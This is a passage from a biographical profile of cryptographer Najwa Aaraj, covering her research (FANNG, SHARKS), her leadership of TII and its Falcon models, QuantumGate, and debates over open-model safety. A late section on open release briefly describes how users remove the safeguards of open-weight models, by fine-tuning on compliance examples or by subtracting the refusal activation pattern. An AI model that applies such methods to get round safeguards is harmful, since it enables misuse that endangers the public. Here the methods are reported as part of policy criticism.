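Each number x is split at random into two shares that add up to x, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime. Either share alone looks like a random number. To add two hidden numbers, each party adds its own shares. To multiply x by y, the parties need a Beaver triple prepared earlier, which consists of shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c = ab.

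1. They reveal d = x − a and e = y − b to each other. This gives nothing away, because neither party knows a or b.
2. Each computes its share of c + db + ea + de, which equals xy.

Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying matrices, so FANNG uses triples made of whole matrices. Some earlier systems got their triples from a trusted helper, which doesn't suit parties who trust no one. In FANNG, a group of dealers makes the matrix triples jointly using homomorphic encryption, and only one of them needs to be honest.

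FANNG protects an honest party even if its partner cheats, whereas many comparable two-party systems assume that both parties follow the rules and only try to learn what they can from the messages. Every hidden number x comes with a hidden check value, x·Δ, and neither party knows the key Δ. To change x by some amount without being caught, a cheat must change the check value by that amount times Δ, which means guessing a very large number. If the check fails, the computation stops, so a cheat can spoil the calculation but has almost no chance of getting a false answer accepted.

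Aaraj and her colleagues tested the online phase, the part that starts once the real data arrive, on three image-recognition networks. These are the two-party times for one run:

| Network | Parameters | No network delay | 0.3 ms delay (same data centre) | 20 ms delay (internet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 60,000 | 10 s | 20 s | 7 min |
| 8-layer network, small photographs | 1.5 million | 109 s | 9 min | 3.4 h |
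| VGG16, small photographs | 37 million | 9 min | 19 min | 5 h |

VGG16 has about 25 times as many parameters as the middle network but takes only 50% longer over the internet, because running time depends more on the number of comparisons than on the number of parameters. After most layers, a network replaces negative values with zero, so it must compare each value with zero to find its sign. When the values are hidden, this takes a separate protocol built on garbled circuits, which are encrypted logic circuits. FANNG prepares the circuits in advance but evaluates them one after another, so the network delay adds up. Without the comparisons, VGG16 takes about 8 minutes at the internet delay. The team calculated that running the comparisons in batches of 100 could bring the full time under 20 minutes, but they had not built that.

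The table also leaves out most of the preparation. For these tests the team simulated the matrix triples, garbled circuits and some of the random values. Just converting the dealers' output for one LeNet run took 13.4 seconds, longer than the run itself took with no network delay. So far the dealers can make only triples, and the two parties have to prepare everything else themselves.

Aaraj and colleagues believe FANNG is the first framework to fully support private neural networks with this level of protection. They left out comparisons with less secure systems because they thought these would be unfair, so the paper doesn't show how much the extra protection slows the system. The code is public, and in March 2025 the journal gave it a "Functional" badge, which means reviewers could run the software but not necessarily that they reproduced the timings.

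Aaraj is listed first of eleven authors on this paper because the names are in alphabetical order, a common custom in cryptography. The earlier ChaCha paper, Farasha and a 2021 paper on searching encrypted data also list their authors alphabetically, so her position on these papers does not show how much she contributed. On the homomorphic encryption survey, which is not in alphabetical order, she is listed last, where heads of research groups often appear.

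### SHARKS: predicting attacks on connected devices

Aaraj also kept working with Jha, her Princeton adviser. In *SHARKS*, Saha, Aaraj and colleagues (2021) tried to predict new attacks on connected devices by learning from old ones. Aaraj was the only one of the four authors not at Princeton.

The researchers began with 41 cases, including the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Mirai botnet. A few, such as the explosion of the Ariane 5 rocket, were accidents, but they exposed faults that an attacker might use. The researchers broke each case into general steps, such as "access ports of network" or "overwrite memory buffer", and merged the sequences into a single graph with 37 steps. Every path from a starting step to a final one is a possible attack. The graph had 51 paths, so merging the 41 known cases had already produced ten new possible attacks without any machine learning.

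The team used machine learning to look for links missing from the graph. They described each step by ten features, such as whether it involved memory, a sensor or malware, and how deep it was in the graph, so a possible link from one step to another was a list of 20 numbers. Their training set had 39 links from the graph and 101 that they judged impossible. This was too small for a neural network, so they trained a support vector machine, which looks for a boundary between two classes of examples.

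That left 1,192 possible links. The model marked 153 as feasible. The researchers checked all 1,192 by hand and agreed with 122 of the model's 153, which are the "122 novel exploits" in the abstract. The model missed no link that they considered feasible, so someone using it would have had to check only 153 links, 87 percent fewer than the full 1,192.

The reported accuracy of 97.4 percent is less impressive given that a model that rejected every link would have scored about 90 percent. The record of zero misses is also doubtful evidence, because the team chose the model's settings to get it. The team reports that many other settings missed more than 60 feasible links. The training set contained only 39 feasible links, so the team must have counted the misses on the test links. The result shows that some setting fits those test links, but not that it would miss nothing on a new system.

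A second trial, on the network that connects the electronic parts of a car, does little to settle this. The model marked 88 of 785 links as feasible. The researchers confirmed 67 of those and again found none that the model had missed. But they had made the car's graph by removing steps from the original graph, so most of the pairs of steps the model classified were not new to it.

An "exploit" is also only a plausible connection between two general steps, such as opening an emailed file and then overflowing the device's memory. Someone would still have to find a device where it worked. The method is more useful as a checklist for people designing defences, and the paper proposes some, including a TPM that checks each stage of startup much as Aaraj's software version had. *GRAVITAS*, a follow-up also from 2021, adds standard scores for how serious each vulnerability is.

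### Robotics, advisory posts and an award

By December 2021 Aaraj was also acting chief researcher of TII's Autonomous Robotics Research Centre. Paladin Capital Group, an American investor in security companies, gives the fullest account of the centre's work, which covered drones and vehicles for land and water, their sensors and control software, and methods for operating them in swarms. Her biographies mention no robot or project that she led there, and dblp lists no robotics paper by her, so this was probably a management job that she held alongside her work in cryptography, her own field.

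Paladin Capital Group announced in *Cryptography and Cybersecurity Expert Najwa Aaraj joins Paladin Capital as Strategic Advisor* that she would help it assess investments in cryptography, security and quantum technology. She also sat on the advisory boards of the American companies Neutigers and Everything Blockchain. She is an adjunct professor at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, a Japanese graduate university that TII's biography mistakenly lists among the start-ups she advises.

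The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi made Aaraj an adjunct professor of machine learning and called her the first woman on that department's faculty (MBZUAI, 2021). She wanted to use machine learning to find weaknesses in ciphers, and cryptography to protect machine-learning models from attack. Her publications partly reflect these aims. In 2023 she and four colleagues published NNBits, which uses neural networks to look for patterns in supposedly random output. That year she also wrote a paper with Preslav Nakov, a professor at the university, on classifying software vulnerabilities automatically.

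Her Technology Innovation Institute and OIST biographies list a Special Recognition award at the Arab Woman Awards in 2021, in almost the same words and without specifying the work it was for. She kept both research posts until, or almost until, she became TII's chief executive in May 2024. The HITB security conference still listed her as chief researcher of the two centres for a talk on 16 May that year.

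## Chief executive of TII since May 2024

On 21 May 2024 TII announced that Aaraj was succeeding Ray O. Johnson, its first chief executive. TII's *Technology Innovation Institute Appoints New CEO to Lead Next Phase* (2024) lists the ten research centres she took over, in fields as varied as biotechnology, propulsion and directed energy. She put the team at "over 1,100 scientists and researchers". In January 2025 she put it at about 1,000, which may just be rounding, and said that they came from 84 countries and that almost 30 percent were women.

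The later figures come from AWS's *Global Tech Leadership* (2025), a podcast interview by an executive at Amazon's cloud-computing company. Aaraj named AWS as one of TII's research partners, and the questions were friendly. She also said the voting-machine attack that drew her to security happened in 2004, which fits her publications better than 2006 does.

She had not seen herself as a chief executive. She told Inc. Arabia in 2025 that she had expected the job to end her technical work but found that it didn't. She said the hard part is deciding which projects to stop and what to restructure, which "takes a toll on you as a person". She stops work that no longer makes sense physically, commercially or financially. She didn't name any cancelled projects or reorganised centres, so outsiders can't judge how much she has changed at TII.

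She was still chief executive on 7 October 2026, when the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan quoted her in that role at the launch of three AI models (*معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية*, 2026).

### The Falcon models

TII's Falcon family of AI models predates her tenure. TII unveiled the first model in March 2023, according to Capacity ME's *Inside Falcon*, and released the largest, with 180 billion parameters, that September. Aaraj told AWS that Al Bannai deserved the credit for pushing the team into language models and for deciding to release them openly. The researchers who build the models work under Hakim Hacid, who leads TII's AI centre. The January 2026 Arabic release has eight authors, including Hacid but not Aaraj.

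These are the main releases since she took over:

| Date | Model | Parameters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Falcon Mamba | 7 billion | general text |
| December 2024 | Falcon 3 | 1 to 10 billion | general text |
| May 2025 | Falcon Arabic | 7 billion | Arabic |
| May 2025 | Falcon-H1 | 0.5 to 34 billion | general text |
| January 2026 | Falcon-H1R | 7 billion | step-by-step reasoning |
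| January 2026 | Falcon-H1-Arabic | 3, 7 and 34 billion | Arabic |
| October 2026 | Falcon-Emirati | 7 billion | Emirati dialect |
| October 2026 | Falcon-ASR | 1.6 billion | speech to text in five languages |
| October 2026 | Falcon OCR Arabic | not given | reading text in images |

The H in Falcon-H1 stands for hybrid. Most language models rely on attention, which compares each token (a word or part of a word) with every token before it. If the text doubles in length, the number of comparisons roughly quadruples. A state-space model such as Mamba keeps a running summary of the text instead, and updates it with each new token:

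h(t) = A·h(t−1) + B·x(t)

y(t) = C·h(t)

Here x is the new token in numerical form, h is the summary and y is the output. Mamba adjusts these weights to suit each token, so it can keep a name and let a filler word fade. Text that is twice as long takes only twice the computation. But the summary has a fixed size, so details get lost.

Each block of Falcon-H1 runs both methods side by side on the same input and merges the results. Attention can look up an exact phrase from many pages back, while the state-space part keeps track of the general context with little computation. TII's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026) credits the design with the "linear-time scalability of Mamba". Only the Mamba half scales this way, because the computation for attention still grows with the square of the input's length, though a hybrid can use less attention. The two larger Arabic models accept 256,000 tokens,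 or about 200,000 words, eight times the limit of Falcon Arabic.

The 34-billion-parameter version of Falcon-H1-Arabic scored 75.36 percent on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, a standard set of Arabic tests. Hacid said in Aletihad's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* that it had beaten models more than twice its size, naming Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Both came out in 2024 and were more than a year old by then. Middle East AI News' *TII announces new Arabic AI model family* notes that the score comes from TII's own run of the tests. TII expects such scores to differ from the leaderboard's by less than a point.

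The larger model scored around 53 percent on AraDice, a test of dialects, no higher than the 7-billion-parameter version. Hacid later described a related problem, in which a model recognised the words of Emirati speech but not the speaker's meaning. To address this, his team built Falcon-Emirati by further training a model on Emirati material, formal Arabic texts about the country's culture, and synthetic data. It scored 84.83 percent on Alyah, a test of everyday Emirati usage, heritage and poetry, ahead of every other open model in the comparison. Hugging Face, where TII publishes its models, lists Alyah as TII's own work. That is understandable, since few others would have bothered to write a test of Emirati dialect, but it means TII evaluated its model with its own test.

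This evidence supports a claim that Falcon is among the best open models for Arabic at these sizes, but not that it is near the top of open-weight models in general. Chinese developers dominate that wider field, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. The largest Falcon model released under Aaraj has less than a fifth as many parameters as the largest from 2023.

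TII presents the smaller size as deliberate. When Falcon-H1 came out, Aaraj told Aletihad that it was for settings "where resources are limited but ambitions are high". Falcon-H1R, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, takes the same approach. It can work through a problem several times and use its own confidence scores to drop the weaker attempts, which reduces computation. Hacid said Falcon-H1R matched or beat reasoning models two to seven times larger.

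### Nvidia and the World Economic Forum

In the January 2025 interview, Aaraj set out two priorities for the year besides language models. The first, which she described as a goal of both TII and ATRC, was to put AI into robots, cars and drones. The second was to train and run models on private data, the problem she and her colleagues had worked on in FANNG-MPC.

The first priority led to TII's best-known partnership of the year. In September 2025 TII and the chip maker Nvidia announced a joint laboratory in Abu Dhabi for AI models, robotics platforms and humanoid robots. In Al Bayan's *الابتكارات البحثية الإماراتية تعزز القدرات الوطنية في مجال الذكاء الاصطناعي* (November 2026), Hacid called it the first of its kind in the Middle East. He described the lab's aims but mentioned no robot or model from its first fourteen months, which is not long for robotics research.

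In January 2026, at Davos, TII and the World Economic Forum announced the Abu Dhabi Centre for Frontier Technologies. It joins a network of Forum centres in countries including the US, Germany and India. Dubai Media Office's *Technology Innovation Institute, WEF announce ‘Abu Dhabi Centre for Frontier Technologies’* lists the centre's fields as quantum computing, robotics, propulsion and space, with related uses of AI. The centre is meant to run pilot projects, hold international meetings and set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies test a technology under relaxed or special rules. Aaraj said the centre would help turn research into "responsibly governed, scalable solutions". The announcement gives no budget and doesn't explain what responsible governance would require of a project.

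Other results from these years came from centres that existed before her promotion. In 2025 these included a thulium fibre laser and Manarat, a set of control electronics for quantum computers. A chief executive can speed up such work or underfund it, but there is no public record of which of these projects she contributed much to.

### QuantumGate

Aaraj's second job is much closer to her own research. VentureOne launched QuantumGate on 13 November 2024 to sell security products based on TII's technology. QuantumGate was VentureOne's third company, after AI71, which builds business software on Falcon, and SteerAI, which makes vehicles drive themselves. TII's *ATRC’s VentureOne Launches QuantumGate to Secure Data for the Quantum Era* (2024) describes two products. QSphere combines a virtual private network (VPN), which is an encrypted tunnel between computers, with a program that encrypts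 emails and files. Salina lets people log in without passwords.

The two ends of a VPN first agree on a secret key by public-key cryptography, then use a faster symmetric cipher for the traffic itself. The first step is the one that a quantum computer threatens most. A cautious designer runs two key agreements, one conventional and one post-quantum, and mixes the results:

session key = hash(elliptic-curve secret ‖ post-quantum secret)

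An eavesdropper then has to break both. This guards against both quantum computers and an undiscovered flaw in the newer algorithm, like the one that suddenly broke SIKE. In March 2025, Aaraj said in Tech Magazine's *Honoring A Trailblazer In Advanced Technologies* that TII was working on such hybrids. The launch announcement names no algorithms, so it is unclear whether QSphere uses a hybrid.

QuantumGate's product with the clearest customer is the Crypto Discovery Tool, which it introduced in May 2025 along with a partnership with the accounting firm PwC. An organisation can't replace RSA and ECC until it knows where it uses them, and they may be in website certificates, old software libraries and door-lock firmware. The tool makes an inventory, flags what is vulnerable and keeps checking for changes. In May 2026 the UAE Cyber Security Council adopted a version for national use. The results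 will feed into a national readiness index, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE builds national quantum defence layer*.

The council will also deploy a VentureOne system for quantum key distribution, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE Cyber Security Council partners with ATRC*. Two parties measure pairs of linked photons and turn the matching results into a key. Anyone who intercepts the photons disturbs them, which the parties can detect by comparing a sample of their results. The method needs special equipment and still depends on ordinary cryptography to prove who is at the other end. For reasons like these, the US National Security Agency does not recommend it for the government's most sensitive systems.

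Aaraj probably became QuantumGate's chief executive some time after its launch, when she spoke only as head of TII. Her official biography gives no starting date for the role. In May 2025 the company's technology chief and the acting head of VentureOne spoke for it. By November 2025 Security MEA's *UAE Cybersecurity Council and QuantumGate Advances National Post-Quantum Readiness* was quoting her as QuantumGate's chief executive, and in May 2026 she was chief executive of both TII and QuantumGate.

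Holding both positions is useful because the company's products are based on cryptography that she helped to develop at TII, and she can take customers' problems directly to the institute's researchers. But she also has a say in what TII studies while running a company that profits from some of its research.

The Cyber Security Council chose QuantumGate's tool. It also oversees the whole country's move to post-quantum encryption under a national encryption policy, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Approves National Encryption Policy for a Post-Quantum Shift*. Its chairman, Al Kuwaiti, co-wrote the November 2025 article with Aaraj urging organisations to act quickly. The byline gives her TII title but omits QuantumGate. Most cryptographers would agree with the advice, and all these bodies belong to the state, so this is hardly a private scheme. But because the researcher,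 the seller and the overseer are so closely connected, an outside test of the products would be more useful than another announcement.

At the launch Aaraj warned that quantum computers could make many current algorithms obsolete "in as little as five to 10 years". Advances in AI have since brought the deadline closer for some. On 5 December 2026, in a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two AI companies announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, though not in the newer US post-quantum standards. They said they would finish their own switch to those standards in the first half of 2027. Aaraj was already interested in using AI to find such weaknesses, and in January 2025 she told AWS that TII was exploring this with neural networks.

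### A board seat and two magazine lists

Aaraj is also on the board of Abu Dhabi Ship Building, which builds naval and commercial vessels. Her TII biography doesn't say when she joined the board. The role fits her time at TII's robotics centre, which worked on unmanned boats. The shipbuilder belongs to EDGE, a defence group once run by Al Bannai, whose career has often overlapped with hers.

Inc. Arabia included her in *Women Of Influence 2025*, a list of 30 women in business in the Middle East and North Africa. In June 2026 Business Today Middle East, published by the Dubai company BNC Publishing, named her among the region's top 50 AI leaders. Staff at each magazine wrote its entry on her. The second entry, *Dr. Najwa Aaraj, CEO, Technology Innovation Institute (TII)* (2026), consists of two paragraphs of career facts close to her official biography and doesn't mention Falcon. The lists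 show that regional business editors consider her prominent, but they are not scientific honours, and neither entry independently assesses her work.

### Research for use and sovereign technology

In interviews, she most often says that research should end in something people use. In September 2025 she called this "research with a purpose" and said TII wanted technology that would not end up on a shelf. She proposed measuring it by how many technologies the UAE has exported and put to use, how many start-ups TII has founded, and what those start-ups are worth. These are sensible measures, but she gave no figures. QuantumGate, SteerAI and Nabat, a VentureOne company that uses drones and AI to replant mangroves, are evidence that some of the work leaves the laboratory. Finding customers outside the Emirati state is a harder test for these companies.

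She also wants the technology to be sovereign, the aim she and Al Bannai had discussed at DarkMatter. At the October 2026 launch she said that sovereign AI needs models that understand language as people speak it every day. This is a stronger case than the one for secret national ciphers, because a foreign company has little commercial reason to study Emirati idioms. The UAE has only partial control, however. It controls the finished model, which nobody abroad can switch off, but TII depends on Nvidia for chips and on Hugging Face, which is based in New York, to distribute its models. The joint laboratory will probably deepen the dependence on Nvidia.

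### Open release and safety

Aaraj made her fullest case for open models to AWS in January 2025. She argued that open release narrows the gap with closed models and speeds up adoption, and that an organisation can keep its data private by running a model on its own machines. She added that work on safety and trustworthiness moves faster when more people have access.

That last argument resembles the one most cryptographers make for publishing ciphers, and it fits poorly with her earlier view that national algorithms should belong exclusively to the state. It is partly right, because outside researchers can examine a downloaded model far more closely than one they can only send questions to. But the comparison with ciphers fails once they find a fault, because users of a broken cipher want to replace it, while somebody who wants help with a crime would rather keep the faulty model.

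The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, objects that developers cannot recall weights after release and that users can remove the safeguards with very little effort. Users can briefly train the model on examples of it obeying harmful requests, or find the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and subtract it. Thousands of models with their safeguards removed are already in circulation, according to the centre. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* cites a warning in the International AI Safety Report that future open models are likely to help even moderately skilled attackers with cyberattacks. The article also defends open models as useful to start-ups, teachers and independent researchers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers assess each model's risks before deciding how openly to release it.

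In her AWS interview, Aaraj did not address the point about recall. The United Nations' AI for Good programme listed her and Hacid to discuss how they were reducing the risks of open models, but the description in its *Open Source AI* names no measures. TII could fairly argue that Falcon adds little danger while stronger open models are available to download, though that argument would weaken if Falcon caught up with them.

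TII's licence offers limited protection against misuse of its Falcon models. *Falcon H1 7B Base*, TII's information page for one of the models, lists its own Falcon licence. This licence is based on Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the material. Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi’s TII Launches Arabic Version of Its Falcon LLM* describes the Falcon licence as promoting responsible and ethical AI. The licence can give TII grounds to act against a company that openly misuses Falcon, but it can't stop an anonymous person from misusing a copy on a laptop.

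The one-paragraph safety note published with Falcon-H1-Arabic warns of bias, invented facts and weaker performance on very long texts, and tells users not to rely on the model alone for medical, legal or financial decisions. The same announcement recommends the largest version for "high-stakes domains", including legal analysis and medical summaries. The note advises users to add "appropriate guardrails" themselves. It reports no test of whether the model would help with a cyberattack or a weapon, or of how it behaves after someone removes its safeguards.

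TII is also less open than IFM, another Abu Dhabi institute. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) reported that IFM released six models with their training data and code in September 2026. For Falcon-H1-Arabic, TII described its mix of about 300 billion tokens of training text and offered the finished models for download. Outsiders can therefore test how Falcon behaves, but tracing a bias to its source is harder.

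Aaraj has said little about the largest risks associated with AI. In her long 2025 interviews with AWS, Tech Magazine and Inc. Arabia, she did not discuss catastrophic misuse, losing control of advanced systems, or alignment (making an AI's goals match human intentions). When she talks about safe AI, she means privacy, security and trust, which are a cryptographer's concerns. In a statement at Davos in January 2026, she called for "responsible and impactful adoption" of new technologies but did not mention any that TII should hold back.
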